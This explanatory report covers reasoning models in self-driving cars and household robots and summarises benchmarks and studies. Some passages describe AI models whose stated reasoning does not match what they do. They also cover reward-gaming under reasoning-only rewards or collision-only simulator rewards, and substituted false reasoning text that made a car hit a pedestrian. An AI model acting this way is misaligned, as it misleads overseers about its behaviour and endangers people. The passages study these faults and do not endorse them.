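In most of Waymo's failures with a known cause, the car detected what mattered and then did the wrong thing. Reasoning models are supposed to help by breaking a strange situation into familiar parts. NVIDIA's Alpamayo is the best-documented attempt, and outside researchers have also tested it.

### How Alpamayo drives

The first version, described in *Alpamayo-R1*, repeats these steps for every decision:

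1. It receives two seconds of images from two front cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, along with the car's recent movements and sometimes a route instruction.
2. An encoder turns each image into about 160 tokens, units that a language model can process alongside words.
3. The language model writes a short reasoning trace. In one example, the trace explains that the car is moving to the right to avoid construction barriers.
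4. A smaller network, the action expert, produces a plan for the next 6.4 seconds, with one acceleration and one curvature for every tenth of a second.
5. Equations of motion convert the plan into a path.

The action expert works by flow matching, which turns random numbers into a plan in a few steps. For training, the developers mix a human driver's real plan a with random noise ε in varying proportions, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the plan, a − ε. On the road, it starts from noise and repeatedly applies

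a_(t+δ) = a_t + δ · v(a_t, observations, trace)

where v is the predicted direction and δ the size of the step. Suppose the right acceleration is −1 m/s² and the random starting value is 3. The direction is −1 − 3 = −4, so five steps of 0.2 each subtract 0.8 and bring the value to −1. The images are an input to v as well, so the network could learn to ignore the trace.

The whole process took 99 milliseconds on a workstation graphics chip, including 70 milliseconds to write the reasoning trace. A car at 100 km/h travels about 2 m in 70 milliseconds.

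Alpamayo uses no lidar or radar. The model card for a later model, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), lists six camera views, text and the car's motion as inputs. Tests of Alpamayo can therefore show what reasoning adds to a car with cameras, but not what it adds to a car with many kinds of sensor.

### Learning to give reasons

NVIDIA's developers found that the explanations in older driving datasets were often vague, or mentioned things like sunny weather that had no effect on the driving. Some also relied on hindsight, because their writers had watched the whole video. NVIDIA's own dataset, Chain of Causation, has 700,000 video segments. For each one, the labeller picks a driving decision, such as yielding or changing lanes, from a fixed list and names only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision. Language models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the labels, and people checked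 or wrote roughly a tenth.

Situations described as rare in these tests aren't always unfamiliar to the car. When choosing training videos, the developers looked for situations such as steering around construction objects. The test recordings came from different places, but a car that handles cones well may be using what it learned from other cones.

The model is then trained with reinforcement learning. It produces several answers to the same scene, each with a reasoning trace and a path, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The first reward is another AI model's score for the reasoning, out of 5. The second is 1 if the path matches the decision in the trace and 0 if it doesn't. The third penalises collisions, jerky movement and distance from the human driver's path.

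| Rewards used | Mark for reasoning | Consistency of trace and path | Average error of path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Reasoning and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| All three | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

Rewarding only the model's reasoning improved its explanations but made them match its driving less well. Someone who judged the model by its explanations would have thought it had improved in every way.

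### What reasoning added

NVIDIA compared Alpamayo with a version trained on the same videos that produced only paths. In the open-loop tests, which use recordings, each model proposed six paths for the next six seconds. The error is the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six.

| Test | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings, ordinary cases: error | 0.834 m | 0.794 m |
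| Recordings, difficult cases: error | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
| Simulation: left the drivable area | 17% (± 3) | 11% (± 2) |
| Simulation: close encounter with another road user | 4% (± 3) | 3% (± 2) |

Reasoning reduced the error by about 5% in ordinary cases and nearly 13% in difficult ones, as its supporters would expect. But a version trained to name its manoeuvre without giving reasons had an error of 0.928 m in the difficult cases, so about half of the improvement there came without any explanation of causes. The measure is also generous, because it allows six paths when a real car has to choose one.

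The simulation covered 75 difficult scenarios of 20 seconds each, so the close-encounter rates correspond to about three scenarios versus two, a difference well within the margin of error. The drop in how often the car left the drivable area is more convincing. Other traffic repeated its recorded movements regardless of what the car did.

NVIDIA also tested the model in a car on city streets and reports that no one intervened. The company doesn't give the distance driven, the number of unusual situations the car met or a comparison with the version that doesn't reason, so the test shows little more than that the model can run in a car.

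A later result makes it harder to attribute good simulation scores to reasoning. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that its camera-only driving model with 68 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) beat Alpamayo 1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, in NVIDIA's own simulator. The Alpamayo models have about 10 billion parameters each. The small model trained in under a day and is far too small to contain a language model like Alpamayo's. It may do worse in the strangest situations, but reasoning clearly isn't the only way to get a better score.

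### The newest versions

Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters and was trained on about 115,000 hours of video. NVIDIA suggests using it away from the road, for example to teach smaller models or evaluate their driving. The newest driving model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, is from November and is much smaller. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes it as suitable for a car's own computer. According to an AI-generated summary of that article, the model takes 160 to 190 milliseconds per decision.

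Alpamayo 2 Edge writes a reasoning trace only when one is needed. This saves time in ordinary driving, but the model must first detect that a situation is unusual. Before it starts reasoning, it could mistake a coned-off lane for an open road.

### Two tests built around rare situations

*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. The first uses the front camera image to describe what other road users are doing and write an instruction, such as to slow down and edge to the right. The second uses that instruction and the image to plan a path.

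SteerVLA scored 90.71 on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator. The best earlier system, SimLingo, scored 4.77 points lower. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, so a car that finishes its route with one penalty of 0.6 scores 60. On 11 kinds of long-tail scenario, including construction zones and accidents, SteerVLA's lead was 8.04 points.

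Reasoning doesn't account for all of this gain. The two-model design scored 88.81 with SimLingo's original instructions as training labels, a gain of 2.87 points. More detailed instructions and reasoning traces together added the other 1.90. The training recordings also came from CARLA, so scenarios that are rare on real roads may have been familiar to the system. Each decision took 2.51 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 70 m, but the researchers did not try to speed up the system for use in a real car.

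A test on real recordings gives stronger evidence about unfamiliar scenes. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) introduced KITScenes LongTail, a collection of 1,000 uncommon scenarios filmed over two years, including road closures, accidents, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. The researchers tested existing models zero-shot, without training them on the collection, and scored each planned path against several acceptable and unacceptable manoeuvres.

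| Model | Writes reasoning | Planning score | Scenarios where it carried out every stated action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epona | No | 2.74 | – |
| UniAD | No | 3.29 | – |
| DMAD | No | 3.52 | – |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 | 29% |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 | 39% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 | 16% |
| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 4.05 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Yes | 4.18 | 33% |

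Three of the four driving models that reason beat all three that don't. But the models also differ in how much driving data they learned from. UniAD learned from nuScenes, which has about five and a half hours of driving, while Alpamayo 2 learned from more than 100,000 hours. The general-purpose models in the last two rows had no special training for driving and still beat every model without reasoning. This supports Huang's claim that knowledge from outside driving can help, although we can't tell how much of their advantage came from writing a reasoning trace and how much from everything else they had learned.

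None of the models was good. Scores between about 3 and 5 correspond to ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed.

### Does the trace steer the car?

A reasoning trace can match a car's movements without causing them. If a light turns red, the language model may write that the car should stop while the action expert independently responds to the red light in the images. Researchers therefore check whether the trace matches the car's path and whether rewriting the trace changes that path.

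Agreement between stated actions and actual driving is poor, as the last column of the table shows. The test is strict, because one mismatch among four steering and acceleration actions counts as a failure. Alpamayo 2 carried out 56% of its stated actions on average, but all four matched only 14% of the time. If the four matched independently at the average rate, all of them would match about 10% of the time, so the strictness of the test partly explains the low score. Even so, the model failed to carry out 44% of its stated actions on average.

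When a model's stated actions disagreed with its planned path, the stated actions were usually better. Wagner and colleagues extracted the actions from the reasoning traces and turned them into paths with a simple model of motion, which typically improved the planning. They also found that removing the reasoning helped some models and harmed others, and that replacing it with nonsense usually had little effect. If reasoning does work out the right answer in a rare situation, the models sometimes fail to use it when they plan a path.

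In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) looked at scenes where the model's reasoning trace mentioned moving left or right. Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance, while AutoVLA's did so in 187 of 202. The result may be a little unfair to Alpamayo, because a small move to the left on a road that bends right can still end on the right. But its "left" and "right" paths typically ended only a centimetre apart, so the stated direction was almost useless for predicting where the car would go.

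They then changed the traces while keeping the images the same. Any change in wording might disturb a network, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

effect = D(path after changing the meaning) − D(path after a paraphrase)

Rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path an average of 0.64 m from the original, about a fifth as far as blanking out its cameras did. An earlier version responded less consistently. Removing the text altogether affected AutoVLA and a model called ORION more than most changes to its meaning did.

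*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger effect on braking. When the researchers replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning on an empty simulated street with text that mentioned a car ahead, Alpamayo travelled 20 m less in six seconds. When a pedestrian was near the kerb and the substitute text falsely described the road as clear, Alpamayo hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it had always stopped when it wrote its own reasoning. The false text made no difference when a stopped car filled the lane, because the obstacle was obvious enough in the images.

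ORION's reasoning traces agreed with its driving more often than Alpamayo's did, but their meaning had little effect on how it drove. Shuffling the words of a trace that made ORION brake barely changed the braking effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" nearly doubled it. Agreement between a model's trace and its path is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning caused the path.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both found that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to meaning, and the larger effects came from a simulator whose images were unlike the model's training data. Nguyen and colleagues think the text had more influence there because the model's vision was weaker, so they treat the size of the effects as an upper limit.

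Reasoning is also supposed to be most useful in unfamiliar settings. On a quiet suburban street in the simulator, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials because its reasoning traces mentioned speed bumps and animals that did not exist. It finished every time with a substitute trace about speeding up, so the trace did control the car in this case.

### Waymo's two speeds

Waymo's cars have a full set of sensors and a slow vision-language model that supplies hints in unusual situations. In December 2025, the company said it had trained this model, which works from camera images, using Google's Gemini. The model and a faster network that combines sensor data both send their results to a third network, which predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's path. In Waymo's example of a burning vehicle on the road, the faster network may detect enough room to pass, while the vision-language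 model identifies the fire as a reason to take another route.

The part that interprets a strange scene therefore depends on cameras, and lidar and radar don't directly give it more to reason about.

Waymo's account gives examples but doesn't compare the same cars with and without the vision-language model. Its crash record covers the whole system, so it can't isolate the model's effect. The closest published measurement comes from EMMA, a research model Waymo described in 2024. EMMA's planned paths improved by 6.7% when it wrote out its reasoning, but it used only cameras and was tested on recordings.

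### Making rare events common

The main alternative is to generate rare events in simulation and train on them. Waymo's world model, announced in February 2026, builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive scenes. Waymo's model produces matching camera and lidar signals, and engineers can describe the scene they want in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant.

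Simulating rare events could prevent many failures, but only by making those particular events familiar. A car that has practised with simulated elephants may be no better prepared for a camel. Somebody also has to think of each event, or build a generator that produces it. A reasoning model could in principle handle a situation that nobody had thought to simulate.

Simulated practice needs suitable rewards too. A car that drives between cones into an empty closed lane hits nothing, so a simulator that rewards progress and penalises only collisions could teach it to do this. The engineers have to know in advance that this is wrong and include a penalty for it.

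Waymo's announcement of its world model gives no figure for how much the generated scenes improve its cars' driving. NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo 2 Edge's performance in simulation rose by 48.9% after practice there with reinforcement learning, in which the model learned from the results of its own driving. This is far more than Alpamayo-R1 gained from reasoning on recordings, but the models and measures differ, and the 48.9% is for driving in general, not rare events. Alpamayo 2 Edge both reasons and trains in simulation, so the two approaches can be combined.

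### No human drivers for comparison

None of these studies reports how well people drive in the same scenarios. The tests on recordings treat a human driver's path as the right answer, so a model can't score better than the driver, even if the driver made a poor choice. KITScenes LongTail is fairer to the models because it accepts several manoeuvres.

Researchers could compare SteerVLA with people by having volunteers drive Bench2Drive's 220 scenarios in a simulator, with the same penalties. For a fair comparison, SteerVLA would have to react in real time, as the volunteers would. It would need to be much faster, because it now makes only one decision every 2.51 seconds.

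## How well do robots cope with new objects, places and tasks?

Household robots face a wider variety of unfamiliar situations than cars do, because roads follow shared rules, while kitchens differ in their cupboards and in where things are kept. Many of the newest robots use vision-language-action models (VLAs), the same kind of model as Alpamayo. Most work from ordinary cameras and the positions of their own joints, so their results mainly show how far training can go without many kinds of sensor.

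### How a VLA learns

As with reasoning models for cars, developers usually start with a vision-language model trained on the web, then train it on recordings of robots at work. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model of this kind from the American company Physical Intelligence. They took a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters and added an action expert like Alpamayo's to produce the movements. Each recording contains observations o (camera images and joint positions), the robot's actions a, and a context C, which includes the instruction. Training adjusts the model π to maximise the average of

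log π(a_(t:t+H) | o_(t−T:t), C_t)

This means the model should assign a high probability to the next H actions in the recording, given the recent observations and the context. For π0.7, H is 50, which is one second of movement on most of the robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 actions, then the model predicts again.

Some of the recordings show failures. People score each recording's quality from 1 to 5 and mark the mistakes, and these labels become part of the model's context. When the model is in use, the developers set the quality to 5 and the mistakes to "false" so that the model imitates the better recordings.

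Training on web data helps a robot recognise things. A model that has learned from thousands of pictures of whisks may find one in a drawer even if no robot recording included a whisk. But those pictures contain no joint angles or forces. The Qwen Team (2026) points out in *Qwen-VLA* that an instruction such as "pick up the red cup" is only a few words long, while the matching movement can take hundreds of numbers to describe. Recognising the whisk is nearly enough if the robot can lift it like a spoon, but if it is tangled up with a potato masher, the robot needs a movement that it can't learn from web pictures.

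In a simulated pick-and-place test in *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Physical Intelligence's earlier model π0.5 succeeded in 84% of attempts with familiar objects, 70% with unfamiliar ones, and 50% when the surroundings were unfamiliar too. Most of the skill carried over to new objects in this task, where the movement stayed much the same.

Ai and colleagues also found a way to use web knowledge to guide a robot's movements. The instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grip the handle, so a separate image generator, trained partly on web images and videos, produces images of what the robot's cameras should show a few seconds later, with the gripper in place. π0.7 then only has to work out the movement that leads from the current images to the generated ones.

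Training on robot recordings can damage what the model learned from the web. A ten-second recording at 50 actions a second contains 500 steps but only one instruction, so the model has far more to learn from the images than from the words. Xu, Zhu and colleagues argue that a new action expert, which starts with random parameters, learns to rely on the images and then passes harmful corrections back into the vision-language model. π0.5 and π0.7 block those corrections. Xu, Zhu and colleagues instead trained the action expert on images and movements first and added the instructions later, which raised their three test scores to 98%, 84% and 58%.

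### Tests that expose memorisation

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a stove, that researchers have long used to compare robot models. Many models now succeed more than 95% of the time, but the test scenes closely resemble the training recordings. Four newer benchmarks test whether the models have learned more than those scenes:

- LIBERO-PRO swaps the positions of objects, or changes the instruction to name a different object in the same scene. A robot that repeats a movement from training fails either way.
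- LIBERO-Plus keeps the tasks but changes the camera angle, the robot's starting position, the image noise, the layout, the background, the lighting or the wording.
- VLA-Arena has 11 groups of tasks involving obstacles, distracting objects, new objects or long sequences. Each has three levels of difficulty, and models train only on the easiest.
- VLA-GAUGE, from October 2026, has 270 scenarios covering six abilities, including spatial reasoning and combining skills. Some follow the patterns in LIBERO's training data, and others break them.

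The table shows success rates in per cent, with a dash where there is no comparable score.

| Model | LIBERO | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus | VLA-Arena | VLA-GAUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0 | 16.0 | – | – |
| π0 | 94.2 | 0 | 53.8 | – | – |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | – | 44.0 | – | 23.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | – | 71.4 | 39 | 24.3 |
| SimpleVLA-RL | 99.1 | – | – | – | 8.0 |
| π0.5 | – | 11 | – | 44 | 57.0 |
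| StellaVLA | 98.8 | – | 85.1 | 63 | – |

A model's LIBERO score is a poor predictor of how it will do on the other tests. SimpleVLA-RL has the highest score on LIBERO and the lowest in the VLA-GAUGE column. On LIBERO-PRO, π0.5 succeeded about 21% of the time when objects had swapped places, but less than 1% of the time when the instruction named a different object.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in *VLA-GAUGE*, with 50 attempts at each scenario. The average success rate was 32.9% in scenarios that followed the training patterns and 7.2% in those that didn't. It was 2.8% for new combinations of skills (compositional novelty), which reasoning is supposed to make manageable, and nine of the models never succeeded at these.

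A model's size did not predict its score. π0.5, with 3 billion parameters, scored 57.0%, while the five models with 7 to 9 billion scored between 8.0% and 24.3%. Evo-1, with 0.77 billion, scored 24.8%, and Nora, which is the same size as π0.5, came last with 6.6%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that π0.5 did well partly because its training data were more varied, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm this.

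The time limit may have lowered the scores. Xiao and colleagues allowed 1.1 times the average number of steps people needed, so a robot that did everything correctly but took 15% more steps than that average would fail. Some of the people would probably have failed too.

On average, the models did worst on spatial reasoning, scoring 13.0%. Xiao and colleagues think this may be because most of the models use flat colour images, and they suggest adding depth measurements. That would be a good use for an extra sensor, but they did not test it.

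To test whether more training data would help, researchers collected 5,200 demonstrations based on scenarios that every model had failed, and trained π0.5 on them. Its success rate on similar, held-back scenarios rose by 72.4 percentage points. Because there were only six test scenarios, the exact figure is not very reliable, but such a large increase suggests that the robot's cameras were already adequate for those tasks.

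### One model, three very different scores

StellaVLA, a model from the company StellarEdge AI, has a success rate of 98.8%, 85.1% or 63%, depending on the benchmark. On VLA-Arena, its success rate falls from 84% at the easiest level to 62% and then 43% at the harder ones. It stays at 80% at all three levels for tasks with new objects, but is only 2% and 0% at the two harder levels for long tasks.

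Unlike most of the other models, StellaVLA also receives one demonstration of the task, with a written plan and a description of each movement (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *StellaVLA*). Without the demonstration, its LIBERO score drops from 98.8% to 62.4%, and a demonstration of the wrong task lowers it to 44.9%. Its lead over π0.5 on VLA-Arena therefore shows that a demonstration helps, but doesn't show that StellaVLA would do better without one. The scores aren't zero-shot in the usual sense, although people benefit from demonstrations too.

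The researchers also ran tests on a real robot arm, with ten attempts per task. StellaVLA succeeded in 34 of 40 attempts at familiar tasks and 15 of 20 when the objects had a different colour or, in one task, were different objects. The unfamiliar task would hardly seem new to a person. The training recordings showed the robot putting blocks in the second drawer, and the test was to put them in the first. StellaVLA, π0.5 and a third model all failed every time, although StellaVLA got furthest.

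### How a robot learns to ignore its instructions

One reason for failures like these is the visual shortcut, in which a model chooses its movements from the scene and ignores the instruction. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *LangForce* how ordinary training data encourage this shortcut.

People usually record robot demonstrations by repeating one task in one scene. If every recording that shows a certain cabinet comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", the words add nothing to the picture. Bayes' rule makes this precise. With v for the images, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action,

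π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

The first factor is the probability of the action given only the scene. The fraction adjusts it for the instruction. If the scene always comes with the same instruction, the probability of that instruction is 1 whether or not the action is known, so the fraction is 1 and

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v)

A model that never uses the instruction can therefore fit these recordings perfectly.

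The same point holds in terms of information. The amount that actions and instructions reveal about each other, once the scene is known, can't be greater than the remaining uncertainty about the instruction:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

If ten instructions are equally common in a scene, H is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If there is only one, H is zero, and the model can't learn from the recordings how to connect words with movements in that scene.

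Lian and colleagues tested how much a model could do without instructions by training one with the instructions hidden and comparing it with an ordinary version.

| Success rate | Instructions hidden | Instructions included |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tabletop tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |
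| SimplerEnv | Near 0% | 55.2% |

On most of these tests, the model could identify the task from the scene. But LIBERO Goal sets ten tasks in the same scene, so a score of 9.8% is about what a robot would get by picking a task at random.

For SimplerEnv, the models were trained on two large collections of real recordings and then tested in a simulator that looked different. The version without instructions fitted the recordings fairly well, with an average error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the ordinary version. Lian and colleagues call these errors comparable, though the first is about 60% higher. In the simulator, the ordinary version succeeded in more than half of its attempts and the version without instructions in almost none, a gap that a developer would not have expected from the training errors alone.

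These experiments show that models can take the shortcut, but not that every ordinary model does. The ordinary version clearly used its instructions on LIBERO Goal. The LIBERO-PRO results are better evidence that some ordinary models take the shortcut, because OpenVLA and π0 were given instructions and still never succeeded when the instruction named a different object.

Lian and colleagues' remedy, LangForce, trains the model to choose actions that reveal which instruction it received. This raised the SimplerEnv score from 55.2% to 66.5%. On a real arm, LangForce put a block in a box in 25 of 30 attempts when the block had a familiar colour, but in only 9 of 30 when it was red, a colour absent from the robot's training. The ordinary version succeeded 21 times with familiar colours and twice with red. Both versions were built on a vision-language model whose training data surely included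 the word "red" many times.

The remedy also has a drawback. In Xu, Zhu and colleagues' LIBERO-PRO tests, LangForce succeeded much more often than π0.5 when the instruction changed (21% against less than 1%) but less often when the objects moved (about 7% against 21%). The researchers suspect that LangForce had learned to rely too much on the words of the instruction. Their own method averaged about 27% on both kinds of change.

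Lian and colleagues think the best long-term solution is to record several tasks in each scene, so that the model has to use the instruction. An extra sensor wouldn't help, because it can only make the scene easier to identify and the instruction easier to guess from the scene.

### Chores in unfamiliar homes

In the largest test in real homes, in September 2026, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its humanoid robots tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels using its new model, Helix 2.5. The robots completed 56% of the trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, gives the count as 237 out of 420 and reports that the evaluation was blind. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 52% and 61%.

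To pass the tidying task, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure, as 腾讯科技 explains in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. Figure had collected no data in the homes, and the toys, towels and bedding were not in the recordings it used to teach the three tasks.

The robots had already trained on all three tasks in other places. Helix 2.5 had also learned from Index, Figure's large collection of recordings of human behaviour, in which each task made up no more than 1.9% of the data. Even 1.9% could be a lot of data. Figure says Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, and at that rate 1.9% of one day's recordings would be about 960 hours. The test is therefore good evidence that robots can do familiar chores in unfamiliar homes, but not that they can do unfamiliar chores.

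Figure also tested a version that had the same hardware and the same recordings of the three tasks but hadn't learned from Index. It succeeded only 9% of the time. Training data alone accounted for the difference between 9% and 56%, since the sensors were the same.

Unlike its predecessor, Helix 02, Helix 2.5 started from random parameters rather than a vision-language model, and Figure trained it on Index alone. Web knowledge is therefore not essential for ordinary chores in new homes, at least with this much human data. A web-trained model might still have an advantage if someone asked the robot to fetch "the thing for mashing potatoes".

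In *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence called generalisation the biggest challenge in robotics, because every home has different objects in different places. Robots running its π0.5 model could put dishes in the sink and wipe up spills in kitchens that weren't in the training data. But in a later study by the company, the model succeeded in less than a third of its attempts at two chores in unfamiliar rooms.

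Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four new kitchens and two new bedrooms, giving it three to six instructions in a row. It did much better than π0.5. It also did better when the instructions went against its training, such as putting the rubbish in the tray for dirty dishes and the dishes in the bin. These instructions directly test whether a robot relies on the visual shortcut, because the scene strongly suggests doing the opposite.

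### New combinations of skills

π0.7 can also combine skills in ways its training did not include. Ai and colleagues had it load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not trained on, while a person coached it with an instruction for each step. They can then use the coaching to train the part of the system that issues instructions, after which the robot does the task without a coach.

In this case, a person broke the unfamiliar situation into familiar steps, at least the first time, and the robot carried them out. Jensen Huang expects reasoning machines to do both. The person's help is still a useful way to teach a robot, because guiding it through a kitchen task is easier than recording hundreds of demonstrations. But we can learn little from the robot's success about whether it could have worked out the steps alone.

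It is also hard to tell how new such tasks are. Ai and colleagues admit their training data are so broad that they generally can't measure this, so they wrote some deliberately odd instructions, such as a request to pick up something for eating soup. π0.7 handled these better than earlier models did, and the generated images improved its performance further.

Physical Intelligence still expects its customers to do some training themselves. In October 2026 it began offering its latest models through an online service where companies upload recordings from their own robots and adapt the model to their tasks (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Fewer customers would need this if the models worked reliably everywhere from the start.

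### Learning from videos of people

Recording people is much cheaper than recording robots, since people already do the housework. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether π0.5 could learn from videos of people something that was missing from its robot recordings. People wore cameras on their heads and wrists, and software tracked their hands. The researchers collected three to five hours of video for each task and mixed it with recordings of robots doing something similar.

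| Task | Score without human videos | Score with them |
|---|---|---|
| Put spices on a rack in a new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser in a new bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clear new objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sort eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

Each score comes from 20 to 40 attempts. The gain with the spices is too large to be luck, but the gain with the dresser could be luck if each version had only 20 attempts.

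In the egg task, the robot learned a sorting rule from human videos. The robot recordings covered putting eggs in cartons but not sorting them, and without the videos the robot placed the eggs more or less at random.

Kareer and colleagues recorded the spice and dresser videos in the same rooms where they tested the robot, so those rooms were no longer entirely new to it. The scores of 32% and 25% are better measures of how it copes with an unfamiliar room. The higher scores show that it can take little effort to make a room familiar to the robot.

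The human videos helped only when the model had already learned from a wide variety of robot recordings. Helix 2.5 learned from human recordings first, which seems to contradict this. The two results may still be compatible, because Figure used vastly more human recordings and then trained the robot on each task.

### What would a person score?

These tests rarely include people. LIBERO-PRO, LIBERO-Plus, VLA-Arena and VLA-GAUGE compare models with one another, and VLA-GAUGE uses human performance only to set its time limits. Figure compared Helix 2.5 with other models, and Kareer and colleagues compared versions of π0.5. None of these comparisons includes a human success rate.

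The only measured comparison with people is on folding a shirt. Ai and colleagues ran the π0.7 model on a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer and heavier than the arms on most of its training robots. The model had learned to fold laundry with other robots but never with these. It did as well as expert operators controlling the same arms remotely and trying the task on them for the first time.

This is a fair comparison of how quickly people and a model adapt to an unfamiliar body, and the model matched the people. It doesn't show that the robot folds shirts as well as a person, because the operators had to use two simple grippers instead of their hands. Most of them could presumably have folded the shirt by hand in a few seconds.

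People would probably succeed at ordinary chores close to 100% of the time. Nearly any adult can put away 15 toys in a stranger's living room, so Figure's 56% is almost certainly well below human level. Completion time would be a more informative measure than success rate. In Figure's video, the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

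A useful test would be to have skilled operators control Figure's robots through the same chores in the same homes, using only data from the robots' own sensors. If the operators succeeded 95% of the time, the robots' bodies and sensors would be good enough, and most of the failures would come from the model. If they succeeded only 60% of the time, better software would make little difference until the robots had better hands or senses.

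## Do robots with more senses cope better with new tasks?

Researchers can find out what another sense adds by running the same robot with and without it. To learn whether that sense helps in unfamiliar situations, they also have to change the task or the objects. Few experiments do both. The ones that come closest involve robot arms with heat, sound and radar sensors, a wheeled robot with lidar, and robot hands with touch sensors.

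### Sensors as tools

In *MuseVLA*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a VLA for a robot arm with a jointed hand, an ordinary camera, thermal cameras, a radar and a set of microphones. They gave it three kinds of task: put the hot, cold or room-temperature drink in a basket, pull the cloth off a hidden ringing phone, and open whichever closed box has something in it.

Suppose the instruction is to pick up the hot mug. The system then goes through these steps:

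1. The VLA takes the camera image and the instruction and chooses a sensor: thermal, sound, radar or none.
2. It writes a short description of what to measure, such as "the mugs".
3. A separate network finds the mugs in the camera image and marks their pixels.
4. Software replaces those pixels with the thermal readings, shown as colours. The result is an ordinary photograph in which the hot mug is bright and the cold one dark.
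5. The VLA receives this picture along with the original and outputs the movement.

For each pixel, step 4 calculates

m = M·s + (1 − M)·o

where o is the colour in the camera image, s is the colour that represents the sensor reading, and M is 1 on the mugs and 0 everywhere else.

A thermal camera produces a picture directly. For the microphones, software makes one by using the slight differences in when a sound reaches each microphone to work out which direction the sound came from. The same method turns the echoes at the radar's antennas into a picture, and the radar can detect objects inside a closed cardboard box. The VLA learned from ordinary pictures, so it gets all three kinds of reading in a form it already handles well.

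### What each part of the design added

Liu and colleagues ran 24 trials with each kind of sensor, or 72 for each version of the system. They recorded separately whether the robot went for the right object and whether it handled the object correctly. For comparison, they trained π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, on the same tasks.

| Model and input | Right object | Correct handling | Whole task |
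|---|---|---|---|
| π0, camera only | 48.6% | 43.1% | 20.8% |
| π0, raw data from all sensors | 86.1% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| MuseVLA, camera only | 41.7% | 43.1% | 22.2% |
| MuseVLA, raw data from all sensors | 91.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| MuseVLA, raw data from the chosen sensor | 93.1% | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| MuseVLA, full version | 95.8% | 77.8% | 76.4% |

With only a camera, both models more or less had to guess which object to pick. With raw sensor data added, π0 usually picked the right one, so it clearly used the new information. But it then handled the objects worse, as did MuseVLA when given raw data from every sensor. Liu and colleagues blame noise in the readings. Overall, π0 succeeded in only five more of 72 trials with the extra sensors, a difference that could easily be luck.

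Adding raw sensor data raised MuseVLA's success rate by 11 percentage points. Giving it only the sensor it had chosen added another 26, and laying the reading over the target added 17 more, for a total gain of 54. The later gains also required the sensors, so we can't conclude that the sensors themselves deserve only a small share of the credit. But how much the same hardware helped depended heavily on how the network received the readings.

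### New tasks for MuseVLA

The robot had learned its tasks from 720 demonstrations. To prepare it for other tasks, the researchers made artificial training data from 9,600 recordings in camera-only datasets. Software added a word such as "hot" to the instruction and painted the relevant object in the matching colour. The artificial data covered more than 1,000 objects and required no thermal camera.

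The robot then attempted tasks that were not in its training, with 16 trials for each kind of sensor. It succeeded in 32 of the 48 trials (66.7%). Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 53% and 78%. On familiar tasks, the same version succeeded 80.6% of the time.

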